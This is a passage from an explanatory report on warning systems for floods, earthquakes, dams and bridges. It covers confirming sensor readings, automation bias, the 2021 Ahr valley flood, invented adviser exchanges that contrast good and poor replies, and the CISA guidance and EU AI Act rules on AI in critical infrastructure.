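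### Graded alerts

The cost-loss rule gives a different threshold for each action. If moving a car uphill costs €20 in time and trouble and saves a car worth €10,000, a probability of 0.2% is enough. If closing a factory costs €100,000 and prevents €1 million of damage, the probability has to exceed 10%. A warning system with only one level applies the same threshold to both decisions, so its warnings will come too late for the car or too early for the factory.

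Kuala Lumpur has 25 stations that measure river levels across the city and sound sirens when the water crosses either of two fixed thresholds, according to Malay Mail.

| Level | Siren | Announcement | What residents should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Slow tempo, high pitch | The river has passed the warning level; prepare to evacuate | Move away from the river, follow official updates, pack documents and medicines |
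| Danger | Fast tempo, very high pitch | The river has passed the danger level; evacuate immediately | Tell neighbours, switch off electricity and gas, go to an evacuation centre or higher ground |

Packing a bag takes little effort, so false alarms at the first threshold do little harm and the threshold can be low. People who have already packed can also leave faster when the second warning comes. The sheriff at Oroville took a similar approach without sirens and issued bulletins on 9 and 11 February telling people to prepare, then ordered the evacuation on the 12th.

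People may not be able to tell Kuala Lumpur's two sirens apart. The City of Seattle reviewers say that the public rarely distinguishes between siren signals. The spoken announcements should help if people can understand them, but many people in Carnation couldn't understand theirs.

A second warning level doesn't protect against a failed sensor, because a jammed gauge may trigger neither siren. A third type of message, reporting that the station has lost its reading during heavy rain, would at least let people know to look for other information.

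### When there is no time to check

Flood officials usually have at least a few minutes to check a reading before they warn the public. Earthquake warnings have to go out within seconds, so an automatic system makes the decision. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's (USGS) earthquake warning system, sent phone alerts for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. A USGS geophysicist said it was probably the agency's first report of a completely non-existent earthquake, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*.

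USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation of the false alert, which doesn't mention AI. The software misinterpreted data from five seismometers as an earthquake. Three produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data centres. A fourth had malfunctioned, and a fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

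ShakeAlert normally needs data from at least four sensors to trigger an alert, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*. This protects well against independent faults, but a single communications fault caused three of these readings. Without it, only two stations would have been wrong, too few for an alert.

One possible remedy is to count stations that share a communications link as a single source. The five stations would then have counted as three, and no alert would have gone out. But in a real earthquake, the software might have to wait for another station. The stations are about 20 kilometres apart, and the fastest earthquake waves travel at roughly 6 kilometres per second, so each extra station could delay the alert by about three seconds. That delay may be too long for people close to the epicentre.

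After the alert went out, staff on watch checked the data, decided the alert was false and removed the earthquake from the USGS website. If they had checked first, nobody would have received a false alert, but in a real earthquake the shaking would have reached many people before the warning did. Taking cover for a few seconds is little trouble, so under the cost-loss rule it is better to send the alert automatically and accept an occasional false one.

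## How people confirm a reading before a warning goes out

When there is time before warning the public, officials can use human validation, in which a responsible person confirms a reading or warning with independent evidence, such as a camera image, a second instrument or a site visit. Having a second person look at the same reading provides no further evidence that it is correct.

### A flood forecaster's review

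The flood forecasting centre in Mainz covers the rivers of Rhineland-Palatinate, in western Germany. Its river model, LARSIM, is a conventional simulation, not AI. According to *Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (Berkler, Bettmann and colleagues, 2022), LARSIM runs automatically every three hours, when the national weather service delivers a new short-range forecast. During a flood, forecasters also run it by hand with different rainfall data and settings, and publish forecasts more often if the expected level changes.

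A forecaster usually starts by comparing the model's output for the past few hours with the gauge. If the model gives 2 metres and the gauge reads 1.2, the gauge may be wrong, the rainfall data may be too high, or the model may be responding too fast. Weather radar helps check the rainfall, and a neighbouring gauge helps check the reading. Someone at the river can also read the graduated staff beside the gauge and phone in the level. This bypasses the sensor, the logger and the data link, but it won't reveal a datum error that the staff and the sensor share.

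The forecaster then has to judge how far to trust the weather forecast. The Mainz centre normally uses 22 forecasts for the next 48 hours. Twenty of them form an ensemble, meaning slightly different but equally likely versions of the coming weather.

On the morning of 14 July 2021, forecasters had difficulty reviewing the prediction for the gauge at Rosport, on the river Sauer. The newest weather forecast arrived late, so the automatic run used an older one and predicted a peak of about 9 metres. With a French weather forecast, the predicted peak was only about 5 metres. The forecasters delayed publication until they had the ensemble results, which spanned more than 3 metres and were all below the 9-metre prediction.

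The river peaked the next day at 9.67 metres, so the prediction that looked most like an error was the closest. Software that discards outliers would have removed it. This is a good reason for a person to find out where an outlier came from before deleting it, although one case doesn't show that outliers are usually right.

### Dams, mines and bridges

Dam owners set out their checks in an emergency action plan. US plans commonly follow guidance from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which has four alert levels. "High flow" means the dam is safe but large releases may cause flooding. "Non-failure" means there is an unusual condition that is not expected to lead to failure. "Potential failure" means there is a problem that could lead to failure, and "imminent failure" means the dam is failing or has already failed.

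Suppose a piezometer reading crosses its limit at night. The operator compares it with readings from neighbouring piezometers and the reservoir level, checks the dam on camera, and sends someone to take a manual reading and look for muddy seepage or fresh cracks. A dam engineer uses this evidence to set the alert level. This can take hours if the problem is developing slowly. If the camera shows water cutting through the embankment, the operator should call the emergency services immediately, because they usually order the evacuation.

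Sharing the calls also saves time. An operator working alone needs 24 minutes to make eight three-minute calls. If everyone who receives a call then helps make the rest, the calls take about 12 minutes.

Mines use a trigger action response plan, which sets out in advance what staff must do at each reading. The table shows an invented plan for a pit wall that a radar monitors for movement.

| Radar reading | Who acts | What they do | Check against other evidence |
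|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 mm an hour | Nobody | Normal work continues | Routine survey |
| 2 to 5 mm an hour | Engineer | Reviews the data | Survey markers on the wall, within 4 hours |
| 5 to 10 mm an hour | Shift supervisor | Moves people away from the wall | Survey markers and a visual inspection from a safe place, within 30 minutes |
| Above 10 mm an hour | Control-room operator | Evacuates the pit immediately | Only after the evacuation |
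| No data for 15 minutes | Shift supervisor | Moves people away from the wall | Second radar or survey markers |

With such a plan, an operator on a night shift doesn't have to find a manager or argue about the cost of stopping work. But the plan works only if the danger affects the chosen measurement. The instruments at Brumadinho detected no significant change before the dam collapsed, so a plan based on movement would have stayed in its first row.

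After a bridge alarm, a control room can slow or stop traffic within minutes and then check cameras and other sensors. An inspector examines the piers, bearings and deck, and an engineer decides whether to reopen the bridge, perhaps with a weight limit. A quick look may miss a broken tendon inside the concrete.

### How long a check can take

In an invented example, a gauge upstream of a town suddenly rises. The water will take 60 minutes to arrive, and the town needs 40 minutes to evacuate:

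time for checking = time until the water arrives − time needed to evacuate

Confirmation can therefore take at most 20 minutes, and in practice the town has less. If the reading was already 5 minutes old when it arrived, and officials need another 5 to approve and send the message, 10 minutes remain. If the water could also arrive 10 minutes earlier than expected, no time is left for checking.

The time left before a warning must go out determines which checks are useful. An operator with 10 minutes can check a second gauge in one minute, look through a camera in two and phone a farmer beside the river in five. An officer who needs 35 minutes to reach the gauge will arrive too late to help decide whether to warn. The operator should still send her immediately, because officials will need her report when they decide whether people can return.

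A plan also needs a rule for what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. If officials warn only after confirmation, a farmer who doesn't pick up the phone can prevent the warning. The safer rule is to warn at the deadline unless someone has found good evidence that the reading is wrong. Tolt Dam's new system could similarly sound the sirens if no operator checked the dam and intervened within 20 minutes.

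### Acting before the check is finished

Officials can take small precautions while someone checks the reading. In the example, they could close the riverside road, tell a care home to prepare its residents, and call in bus drivers as soon as the gauge rises. If this cuts the evacuation time from 40 minutes to 30, it leaves 20 minutes for checking instead of 10.

In December 2025, Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains over Lancaster's Carlisle Bridge while staff inspected it for damage. A picture that appeared to show serious damage to the bridge had spread on social media after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake. The picture is suspected to be AI-generated. Network Rail learned of it at about 00:30 on 4 December, according to Luck's *Fake AI-generated image of damaged bridge causes rail disruption*. The stoppage lasted about an hour and a half and affected 32 passenger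 and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The earthquake caused no reported damage.

If AI was involved, it created false evidence rather than misinterpreting a sensor. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the rail minister, Lord Hendy, said that Network Rail treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from the public. Under Network Rail's protocol, response teams warn or stop trains and send staff to inspect. Meanwhile, they compare the report with information from drivers, CCTV and structural monitoring systems.

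Stopping the trains before checking the bridge was reasonable, even though the picture was false. Suppose the stoppage cost £50,000 and an accident on a damaged bridge would cost £100 million. The cost-loss rule justifies stopping trains if the probability of serious damage is above 1 in 2,000. Staff who had seen a picture of a broken bridge, and knew there had been an earthquake earlier that night, could hardly rule out a probability that high from their desks. The hundreds of people sharing the picture added no evidence, because they were all sharing the same one.

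Fake pictures are easy to make, so frequent hoaxes could make this policy expensive. A camera or a working structural sensor on the bridge would shorten each stoppage without requiring staff to judge whether a picture looks real.

### Why an all-clear needs stronger evidence

Officials need more evidence to cancel a precaution than to issue one, because one credible sign of danger is enough to issue it, while cancelling it requires ruling out every likely way the danger could still be present. For example, a camera at the gauge may show a calm river while a flood is still on its way from upstream.

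The cost-loss rule also requires stronger evidence for an all-clear than for a warning. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a warning is justified above a flood probability of 2%. If the probability starts at 1%, evidence about twice as likely with a flood as without one is enough to justify a warning. But if an alarm has already raised the probability to 30%, officials need evidence more than 21 times as likely without a flood as with one to bring it back below 2%.

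A camera image of low water might be 9.5 times as likely without a flood as with one. That lowers the probability of a flood from 30% to about 4%, which is still high enough that the warning should stay in place. If an officer upstream then also reports normal water, and her report is five times as likely without a flood as with one, the probability falls to about 0.9% and officials can cancel the warning. This calculation works only if her report is independent of the camera image.

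Cancelling too early may also be worse than never warning, because people who have just returned home may be slow to leave again.

### Whether forecasters improve on learned models

These checks take staff and time, so an agency may ask whether a learned model could do without them. *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test so far. It compares learned models with the real forecasts of the California Nevada River Forecast Center, where professional forecasters adjust the output of conventional models. The test covered 50 places from 2012 to 2022, with forecasts from 1 to 96 hours ahead.

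The centre's forecasts were better overall for both river flow and flood alerts. According to Eos, learned models could do better at very short lead times, but their accuracy fell quickly as the lead time grew. This qualifies the paper's abstract, which says that the centre did consistently better at lead times up to 96 hours.

Tran and colleagues gave the learned models observed weather data, an advantage no real forecaster would have, while the centre had to use biased weather forecasts. The models still performed worse than the centre, so better rainfall data can't explain the gap. According to Eos, forecasters did better because they can recognise model errors and compensate for poor data.

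That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate human skill. The centre's forecasts come from a conventional model and the people who adjust it, so some of the advantage may come from the model. The forecasters may also have had information that the learned models lacked, such as plans for dam releases. To measure what people add, researchers would need to compare the centre's forecasts with the unadjusted output of its own model.

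*Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* (McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared a neural network with official US National Weather Service forecasts, which experts make with a physical model. The experts were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the neural network was significantly better after that. In the California and Nevada study, by contrast, the forecasters' advantage was generally larger at longer lead times.

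In each study, experts beat a good learned model at some lead times that matter for warnings. The studies used different learned models, so their results can't be used to determine the lead times at which people help most. An agency should therefore test a model against its own forecasters, on its own rivers and with only the data that would have been available at the time, before reducing human review.

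#### Building the review into an AI system

*Community HydroAgent* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting system that combines a language model with human approval. The language model compares a coming flood with past floods and estimates ranges for its peak and volume. Software uses those ranges to choose settings for a conventional river model, which calculates the forecast. The system pauses for an expert to approve the estimate, the settings and each stage of updating the forecast with new readings. People also review the final warning.

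In a test on the South Yamhill River in Oregon, the observed peak fell within the estimated range, with a tolerance of 5%, in 10 of 14 floods. When Yang and colleagues also stopped using the language model to narrow the choice of settings, the median Kling–Gupta efficiency, on which a perfect forecast scores 1, fell to 0.662. With the language model, it had been between 0.723 and 0.753, depending on which model they used.

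These results show that the language model helped to choose settings, but not whether the experts would catch its mistakes. The range was wrong in the other 4 floods, and a reviewer who sees only the range and a fluent explanation of it has little reason to object. A fairer test of the approval steps would insert wrong ranges and faulty readings and count how many the reviewers reject.

### How human checks fail

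People often defer to automated advice even when they have better evidence. For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right.

When the aid failed to mention a problem, students using it missed the problem about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. These were students in a simulation, not trained forecasters, so the percentages don't transfer directly to a flood centre. But the students also had an advantage that flood forecasters rarely have, because their instruments were always right.

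Missed problems are a particular concern in what Eos calls a "forecasters-over-the-loop" system, in which people supervise automatic forecasts and intervene only when necessary. If the software doesn't flag a problem, the supervisor has to notice it unprompted. One remedy is for forecasters to write down their own estimate before they see the model's, at least for some forecasts, so that any disagreement is visible.

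Too many false alarms can also cause failures, because the operator will probably start to check them less carefully. If an operator is responsible for 200 sensors that each send a reading every ten minutes, and a detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of readings, the operator will get about 29 false alarms a day. Checking them properly, at 15 minutes each, would take more than seven hours.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995) that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If a quarter of alarms are true, an operator who responds to a quarter of them without knowing which are true will miss three quarters of the real events. Grouping alarms that share a cause, such as a failed data link, reduces the number of alarms without raising the threshold for any one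 sensor.

A check also fails if the second piece of evidence depends on the first. The gauge at Altenahr, on the German river Ahr, has a pressure probe as its main sensor and a pneumatic bubble sensor as its backup. Both are in the same shaft, according to PrePEP-Conference's *Altenahr gauge* (2025). The backup can reveal a broken probe because the two sensors work differently. However, mud in the shaft could affect both, and a flood that destroys the station removes both.

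Even good evidence doesn't help if nobody has clear authority to act on it. In Texas in 2025, a firefighter asked for a phone alert, and a dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Validation can also delay the evidence. In Valencia in 2024, technicians had to validate flow readings before e-mailing them, and no e-mail about the Poyo ravine went out for two and a half hours. Sending the raw reading immediately, marked as unconfirmed, and the validated one later would avoid this delay.

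### The Ahr valley, July 2021

Several of these problems occurred together on 14 July 2021, when a flood killed 134 people in the Ahr valley in Rhineland-Palatinate. AI was not involved. The river forecasts came from the LARSIM model and the staff in Mainz, and people decided how to act on them.

There were early signs of danger. The soil was already very wet, and the European Flood Awareness System, which issues flood forecasts for the continent, sent a flash-flood notification for the area at 11:25 on 13 July. That afternoon, the state's environment agency, which runs the Mainz centre, set its own warning for the Ahr to yellow.

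The table shows what followed at Altenahr on 14 July. The highest stage on record there was 371 centimetres, from 2016.

| Time | Forecast peak (cm) | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 225 | |
| 11:17 | | Warning raised to red, with an alert through the KATWARN phone app |
| 15:26 | 519 | |
| 17:17 | | Warning raised to purple, the highest level, with another KATWARN alert |
| 18:25 | 406 | |
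| 19:57 | 530 | |
| 20:43 | 692 | |
| 20:45 | | Gauge record ends at 575 cm |
| 22:24 | 707 | |
| 23:09 | | District calls for evacuation near the river |

The river eventually reached about 10 metres. Berkler and colleagues reconstructed this level from flood marks. They put the peak at around midnight in one passage and at about 2:00 in another.

#### The forecast that fell

The most misleading update came at 18:25, when the forecast peak dropped by more than a metre because a new weather forecast showed less rain over the Ahr. An official who compared the new peak with the previous one could easily have concluded that the danger was passing.

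The gauge readings were inconsistent with that conclusion. The river was rising by 13 centimetres an hour at 14:00, 44 at 18:00 and 150 just before the gauge failed. If it had not risen faster than that earlier in the evening, it was already above 406 centimetres by 19:45 and passed the next forecast peak of 530 centimetres by about 20:27, half an hour after that forecast was published.

The lower forecast was still 35 centimetres above the record, and the agency kept the warning at purple. Officials therefore had reasons to continue precautions, although they would have had to look beyond the latest number to see them. One revised weather forecast was far too little evidence to meet the standard for an all-clear.

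The website showed the forecast for smaller rivers as a single dotted line labelled an estimate, which made the uncertainty hard to see. For the 14:00 forecast, the peaks from the agency's 20 ensemble runs spanned more than 350 centimetres. The agency has since decided to show an uncertainty band. *Why Warning Systems Fail* (Meissner and Buzoianu, 2026), which compares the 2021 floods in Germany with floods in Romania in 2024, also names communicating uncertainty among the main lessons, along with better timing and coordination.

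#### Losing the gauges

The forecasters lost much of their evidence as the flood grew. At Müsch, upstream of Altenahr, the main sensor failed at 15:30, and a power or mobile network failure interrupted the data link during the afternoon. The backup sensor recorded 395 centimetres at 19:15, before the flood destroyed the station. It then sent clearly wrong values late in the evening, but the forecast calculation did not use them.

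Across the Eifel, the region around the Ahr, more than half of 42 gauges stopped transmitting during the flood. The 23 most important had a second sensor, logger, power supply and data link, but the flood knocked out power and mobile networks over a wide area. Many loggers kept recording, but staff could recover the readings only when it was too late for a warning.

The forecasters also had no measurements to support converting such high stages to discharge. The rating curve at Altenahr ended at about 510 centimetres, and its top section was already an extrapolation. They extended it by hand during the afternoon and evening.

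After the gauge failed, the forecasts probably lagged behind the actual water level. If the river kept rising at 150 centimetres an hour, it reached 707 centimetres at about 21:40, about 45 minutes before the agency published that figure as its forecast peak. Only someone at the river could have told the forecasters how high the water was. Shortly after 22:00, a police helicopter crew filmed people on roofs in the valley, but the footage became public only in autumn 2022.

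#### What the agency could have known

Berkler and colleagues conclude that nobody could have predicted a 10-metre flood from the available data. The agency was assessing its own work, but its physical explanation is convincing. Debris blocked the bridges, water backed up behind them, and surges followed when they broke. The agency calculates that the peak would otherwise have been 2 to 3 metres lower. The late forecasts of about 7 metres were therefore close to what the river might have reached without the bridges, which LARSIM couldn't represent.

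Officials didn't need to predict 10 metres to order an evacuation. The 15:26 forecast came more than five hours before the gauge failed and was almost 1.5 metres above the record. Berkler and colleagues say that the warnings together clearly pointed to a very large flood.

A programming error also stopped the e-mails that should have told district authorities about each KATWARN alert. The agency considers this minor because its other channels worked. The district of Ahrweiler had a separate service that automatically e-mailed forecasts for individual gauges, but those e-mails went out after scheduled model runs, while the agency published the evening's extra, manual forecasts on its website. An official who relied on the e-mails could have been working with an older, lower figure.

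#### The decision to evacuate

At 23:09 the district of Ahrweiler, which was responsible for the emergency response, called on people within 50 metres of the river to leave their homes. That was nearly six hours after the purple warning and almost two and a half hours after the forecast of 692 centimetres. By then many people could no longer leave safely, and in many places the flood spread far beyond 50 metres.

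The gauge was still working when the agency issued its highest warning, so a missing reading can't explain most of this delay. The falling forecast may explain part of it, but only until 19:57, when the forecast rose above its afternoon level. After that, officials had a rising forecast, a river climbing faster than predicted, and then a gauge that stopped while the water was rising steeply. A trigger action response plan could have made any of these a reason to evacuate without further confirmation.

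In September 2021, opposition members of the state parliament called for an inquiry into what the authorities had known and who was responsible (Baldauf, 2021, *Einsetzung eines Untersuchungsausschusses zur Flutkatastrophe in Rheinland-Pfalz*). Prosecutors in Koblenz separately investigated the former head of the district and a member of his emergency staff, and closed the case in April 2024 without bringing charges.

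## What an AI adviser should say, and what guidance and law require

Forecasters and engineers can check a reading before they act on it, but a resident who asks a language model about the river may act on the reply within minutes, before anyone else has read it. The reply therefore has to include whatever the resident needs to judge how far to trust it.

### What a responsible reply contains

A reply should give the reading with its unit, station and time of measurement, as in "2.10 metres at the mill gauge at 18:05, 40 minutes ago". If it says only "the river is at 2.10 metres", the reader can't tell that the reading is old. If the model didn't receive the time, the reply should state this and not present the reading as current.

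The reply should also explain what this particular reading can't show, for example, "This gauge is downstream of you, so the flood would reach you first." A general warning that "sensors can be inaccurate" is true of every sensor, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

The reply should next suggest the check most likely to settle the doubt. The check has to be quick enough to matter and safe for the person making it, so an adviser should never send a resident to the river to look at the water. The reply should also suggest an interim step that would do little harm if it turned out to be unnecessary.

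Finally, the adviser should name who can issue a warning or close a bridge. It shouldn't announce an evacuation or declare a road safe, but people can go upstairs to escape a flood without official permission.

The order of information in a warning depends on the reader. A resident in danger may read only the first line, so it should contain the action to take. An engineer usually needs the evidence first.

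### Why one normal reading never supports an all-clear

A normal reading may come from a jammed gauge, but even a perfect gauge can't rule out a flood. In an invented example, a house has a 10% chance of flooding tonight, half from the river upstream of the gauge and half from a side stream and overflowing drains. If a reading ruled out a flood from upstream, then of the original 100%, 5% would remain for flooding and 90% for no flooding, so the chance of a flood would be 5/95, or about 5.3%.

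That is still well above the 2% that justified a warning in the earlier cost-loss example. Repairing or replacing the gauge wouldn't lower it, because the remaining danger comes from water that the gauge doesn't measure.

### Why constant hedging also does harm

An adviser that attaches the same caution to every reply doesn't help people tell danger from safety. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the river and 20 of them are in danger. If all 1,000 get the caution, 2% of those who receive it are in danger, the same as before they asked. If the adviser gives urgent advice to only 100 people, including 18 of the 20, 18% of that group are in danger, compared with about 0.2% of the rest. The other 900 replies still shouldn't promise safety, because two of those people are in danger.

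A brief search found no study that measured the harm from constant hedging, so the case against it rests mainly on this kind of reasoning. But Tran and colleagues, in their work on flood warnings and community decisions, argue that failing to describe uncertainty reduces confidence in warning systems. A caveat is worth including if it would change what the reader does next.

### A resident asks whether to stay

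In this invented exchange, a resident writes that it has been raining hard and the river gauge has shown 2.10 metres for three hours, and asks whether to stay at home. A poor answer would be:

> The river has been stable at 2.10 metres for three hours, well below the flood level of 3 metres. You can safely stay at home, but keep monitoring the situation.

The numbers in this answer may all be correct, but it is a mistake to conclude that the river is stable, because a flat record during heavy rain is a reason to suspect a jammed gauge. The advice to "keep monitoring" makes things worse if the resident follows it by watching the same gauge.

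A good answer would be:

> Don't rely on that reading. If you're on the ground floor or in a basement, go to a higher floor now with your phone, medicines and a torch. Don't go down to a garage or drive through water. If you have no higher floor, go to higher ground nearby, but only if the route is dry. Evacuate if the emergency services tell you to, whatever the gauge shows. Call 112 if water is coming in or you can't get out. The gauge may be stuck, because river levels usually change during three hours of heavy rain. Even a working gauge can't detect water from side streams or drains. I don't have the time of its last reading or the official alerts for your area. If you tell me your town, I'll look for both, and for a gauge upstream.

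The offer at the end is appropriate only if the model has tools to look these things up. Otherwise the answer should tell the resident where to find the alerts.

Leaving can be more dangerous than staying, so the answer doesn't simply tell the resident to leave. Tran and colleagues cite evidence that floods mainly kill people travelling outdoors, not those sheltering inside. But sheltering on a low floor is dangerous too, since most of the people who died in Benetússer in 2024 were in garages. An upper floor may not be enough in a very deep flood like the one in the Ahr valley, so an evacuation order takes priority.

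A refusal such as "I can't give safety advice, please contact the authorities" would also be a poor answer. The resident would still have only the 2.10-metre figure to judge by, and the emergency line may be busy.

### An engineer asks about a jump on one sensor

In a second invented exchange, an engineer looks after a concrete bridge with 20 strain gauges. At 03:40 gauge S14 jumped from 85 to 240 microstrain, or millionths of its length, and stayed there. The other gauges didn't change. The engineer asks whether S14 is faulty. A poor answer would be:

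> Only one sensor changed, so this is almost certainly a sensor fault. Exclude S14 from the alarm system and recalibrate it at the next maintenance visit.

A fault may well be the most likely explanation, but a small crack could also affect only the nearest gauge. Anyone who followed the advice would switch off the one sensor close enough to detect such a crack.

A good answer would be:

> These readings can't distinguish a sensor fault from local damage, because a loose connection or a crack beneath S14 could cause a jump on that sensor alone. I suggest first checking whether the logger restarted or anyone worked on the system at about 03:40, then comparing S14's response to heavy lorries with its response last week. A stronger response would suggest a crack opening under the gauge, but a weaker one would be inconclusive, because a loose gauge and a crack just beside the gauge can both reduce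 the response. I recommend keeping S14 in the record, marked as unconfirmed, and arranging a close inspection of the concrete. If this part of the bridge is critical, I also recommend immediately asking whoever has authority over traffic whether to keep heavy vehicles off until the inspection.

The inspection has to be close because the crack could be tiny. If S14 is 100 millimetres long, an extra 155 microstrain stretches it by only 0.0155 millimetres, less than a fifth of the thickness of a sheet of paper. An inspector looking up from the road wouldn't see that, so an adviser shouldn't treat finding nothing from there as proof of a sensor fault.

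The engineer can probably use this answer better than the resident could, because she has the maintenance log and can send someone to the bridge. The model helps her mainly by keeping her from accepting the convenient explanation too early.

### The December 2025 guidance on AI in critical infrastructure

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives voluntary advice to operators of critical infrastructure. CISA, the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, and ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, published it on 3 December 2025 with partners including the FBI and agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Operational technology (OT) means equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes, such as the opening of a dam's gates.

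The agencies are clearest about language models under "Reliability" in a table of risks, where they write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible but false information that operators then use.

The same table covers several problems that affect sensor readings:

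- Poor or inconsistent sensor data limits how good a model can be, and collecting good data is hard when the sensors are spread over a wide area.
- A model can become less accurate when new data differ from its training data. The agencies call this "model drift", which can happen even if every sensor is accurate.
- False alarms distract operators and can lead them to make further mistakes.
- Operators who depend on AI can miss a danger that the AI misses, and can lose the skill to run the equipment without it.

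CISA and ASD's ACSC also describe where operators typically use each kind of AI, based on a standard model that divides an industrial network into levels. Sensors are at level 0, controllers at level 1, and supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3. Operators typically use predictive machine-learning models at these levels and language models in business networks, at levels 4 and 5, possibly with data exported from the operational network. This describes current practice and isn't a rule, but it is consistent with the warning about safety decisions.

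The second of the guidance's four principles, on choosing where to use AI, recommends pushing data out of the operational network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. This protects a dam's controls from an attacker who has taken over the AI system, but it also means the AI works from a copy of the data and can't trigger a new sensor reading. The exported data therefore needs to include the time of measurement and any quality flags.

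The second principle also advises operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. AI shouldn't have much active control without human involvement. Operators should also ask vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

The fourth principle, on oversight, begins, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Under it, operators should find out how often the system raises false alarms and misses real events, compare the false alarm rate with the base rate of real events, and log the system's inputs and outputs. Elsewhere, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses.

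One worked example in the guidance is less careful. It describes an invented AI system that predicts generator failures, and the only risk it lists is that a false alarm might lead staff to replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be much worse, and an operator who copied the example for a dam would leave out the main danger.

It is also unclear how far the guidance covers flood warnings. A language model that decides when to open a spillway gate is clearly making a safety decision in an OT environment, but one that tells a resident whether to stay at home is not controlling any equipment. The reasons behind the guidance's warning apply to both, since invented information is at least as dangerous to a resident who has no instruments to check it against.

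### Whose warning an adviser should pass on

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather and water, wants people to receive warnings from one official source. In a call for cooperation on AI, WMO (2025) stressed the "single official and authoritative voice" of national weather and water services. It also insisted that AI complement existing forecasting methods, not replace them, Meteorological Technology International reports. WMO says services must rigorously verify AI products before using them in their operations.

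An adviser that followed this guidance would quote the official warning, link to it and avoid issuing a rival one. This is sensible because conflicting warnings can leave people waiting to find out which is right.

But warnings from a single official source can come late or not at all. In Valencia the phone alert arrived after the water had reached some towns. Tran and colleagues cite research on the 2021 floods in Germany and Belgium which found that many residents didn't get official warnings in time, and that those who evacuated relied mainly on other people and on what they could see around them. An adviser that told people to wait for an official alert would have delayed some of these evacuations.

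A reasonable compromise is to treat official warnings as a minimum. The adviser should never advise less caution than the authorities do, but it can recommend going upstairs before they issue a warning.

### What the EU AI Act counts as high-risk

Apart from banning some uses of AI, the EU's AI Act imposes its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. AI can fall into this category as a safety component of certain regulated products or through a use listed in Annex III. Those uses include safety components for managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

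In May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines aren't binding, and the final version may differ.

According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system is high-risk under the draft only if it is a safety component, it is used in one of the listed sectors, and a government has designated its operator a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk on one operator's bridge and not on another's.

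A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure against risks that could lead to physical harm or damage. Systems that only inform, support or optimise don't qualify. The table applies the draft to some invented systems, assuming each operator is a critical entity.

| System | Likely high-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends flood maps to emergency managers | No | Flood warning isn't a listed sector, and the system only informs |
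| Closes a riverside road when the water rises | Yes | It directly protects road traffic |
| Detects overweight lorries on a weak road bridge | Yes | It closely matches one of the Commission's examples |
| Flags unusual strain on a road bridge for an engineer to check, alongside regular inspections | Probably not | It resembles the Commission's predictive-maintenance example |
| Closes the same bridge automatically | Probably | It acts directly to prevent harm |
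| Controls the gates of a drinking-water dam | Probably | It could protect the water supply directly |

Public flood warning therefore seems to fall outside the critical infrastructure category, although people's lives depend on it. The closest example in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* is a system that links live water levels to lock management for road traffic, including when there is a risk of flooding, and it falls within the category because it protects the road.

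A flood adviser might still be high-risk under a separate entry in Annex III, which covers AI that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for sending emergency services. A system that answers residents' requests for help during a flood could fall under that entry if it also decides which requests are urgent.

Bridge monitoring is harder to classify because the European Commission's examples support different classifications. The Commission treats a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk, because if it failed, a potential collapse could go undetected until too late. The same reasoning would apply to a strain detector. But the Commission excludes predictive maintenance from that category when other safeguards exist and the infrastructure can operate safely without the AI.

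Its examples for electricity grids have the same problem. In them, a system is high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not if it detects anomalies for a human operator to check. Lawyers could cite either example for a bridge detector whose alarms go to an engineer.

Whether a detector counts as high-risk probably depends a lot on what else protects the bridge. A detector that supplements regular inspections is easier to exclude than one that replaces them, so an owner who cuts inspections to save money may bring the detector into the high-risk category. Railway bridges aren't part of "road traffic", so a detector on one would have to qualify on other grounds.

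#### General-purpose models and usage policies

The way a developer describes a general-purpose language model can make it high-risk, even though the model isn't made for bridges or floods. According to the European Commission, a model's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if its terms of service, usage policy and advertising present it as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms isn't enough if the developer's examples or marketing promote them.

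A developer therefore couldn't avoid the rules by banning critical infrastructure in its usage policy while advertising the model to dam operators. But if the developer consistently excluded that use, and a water company turned the model into a safety component against the developer's terms, the company could take on the legal duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or puts it on the market under their own name.

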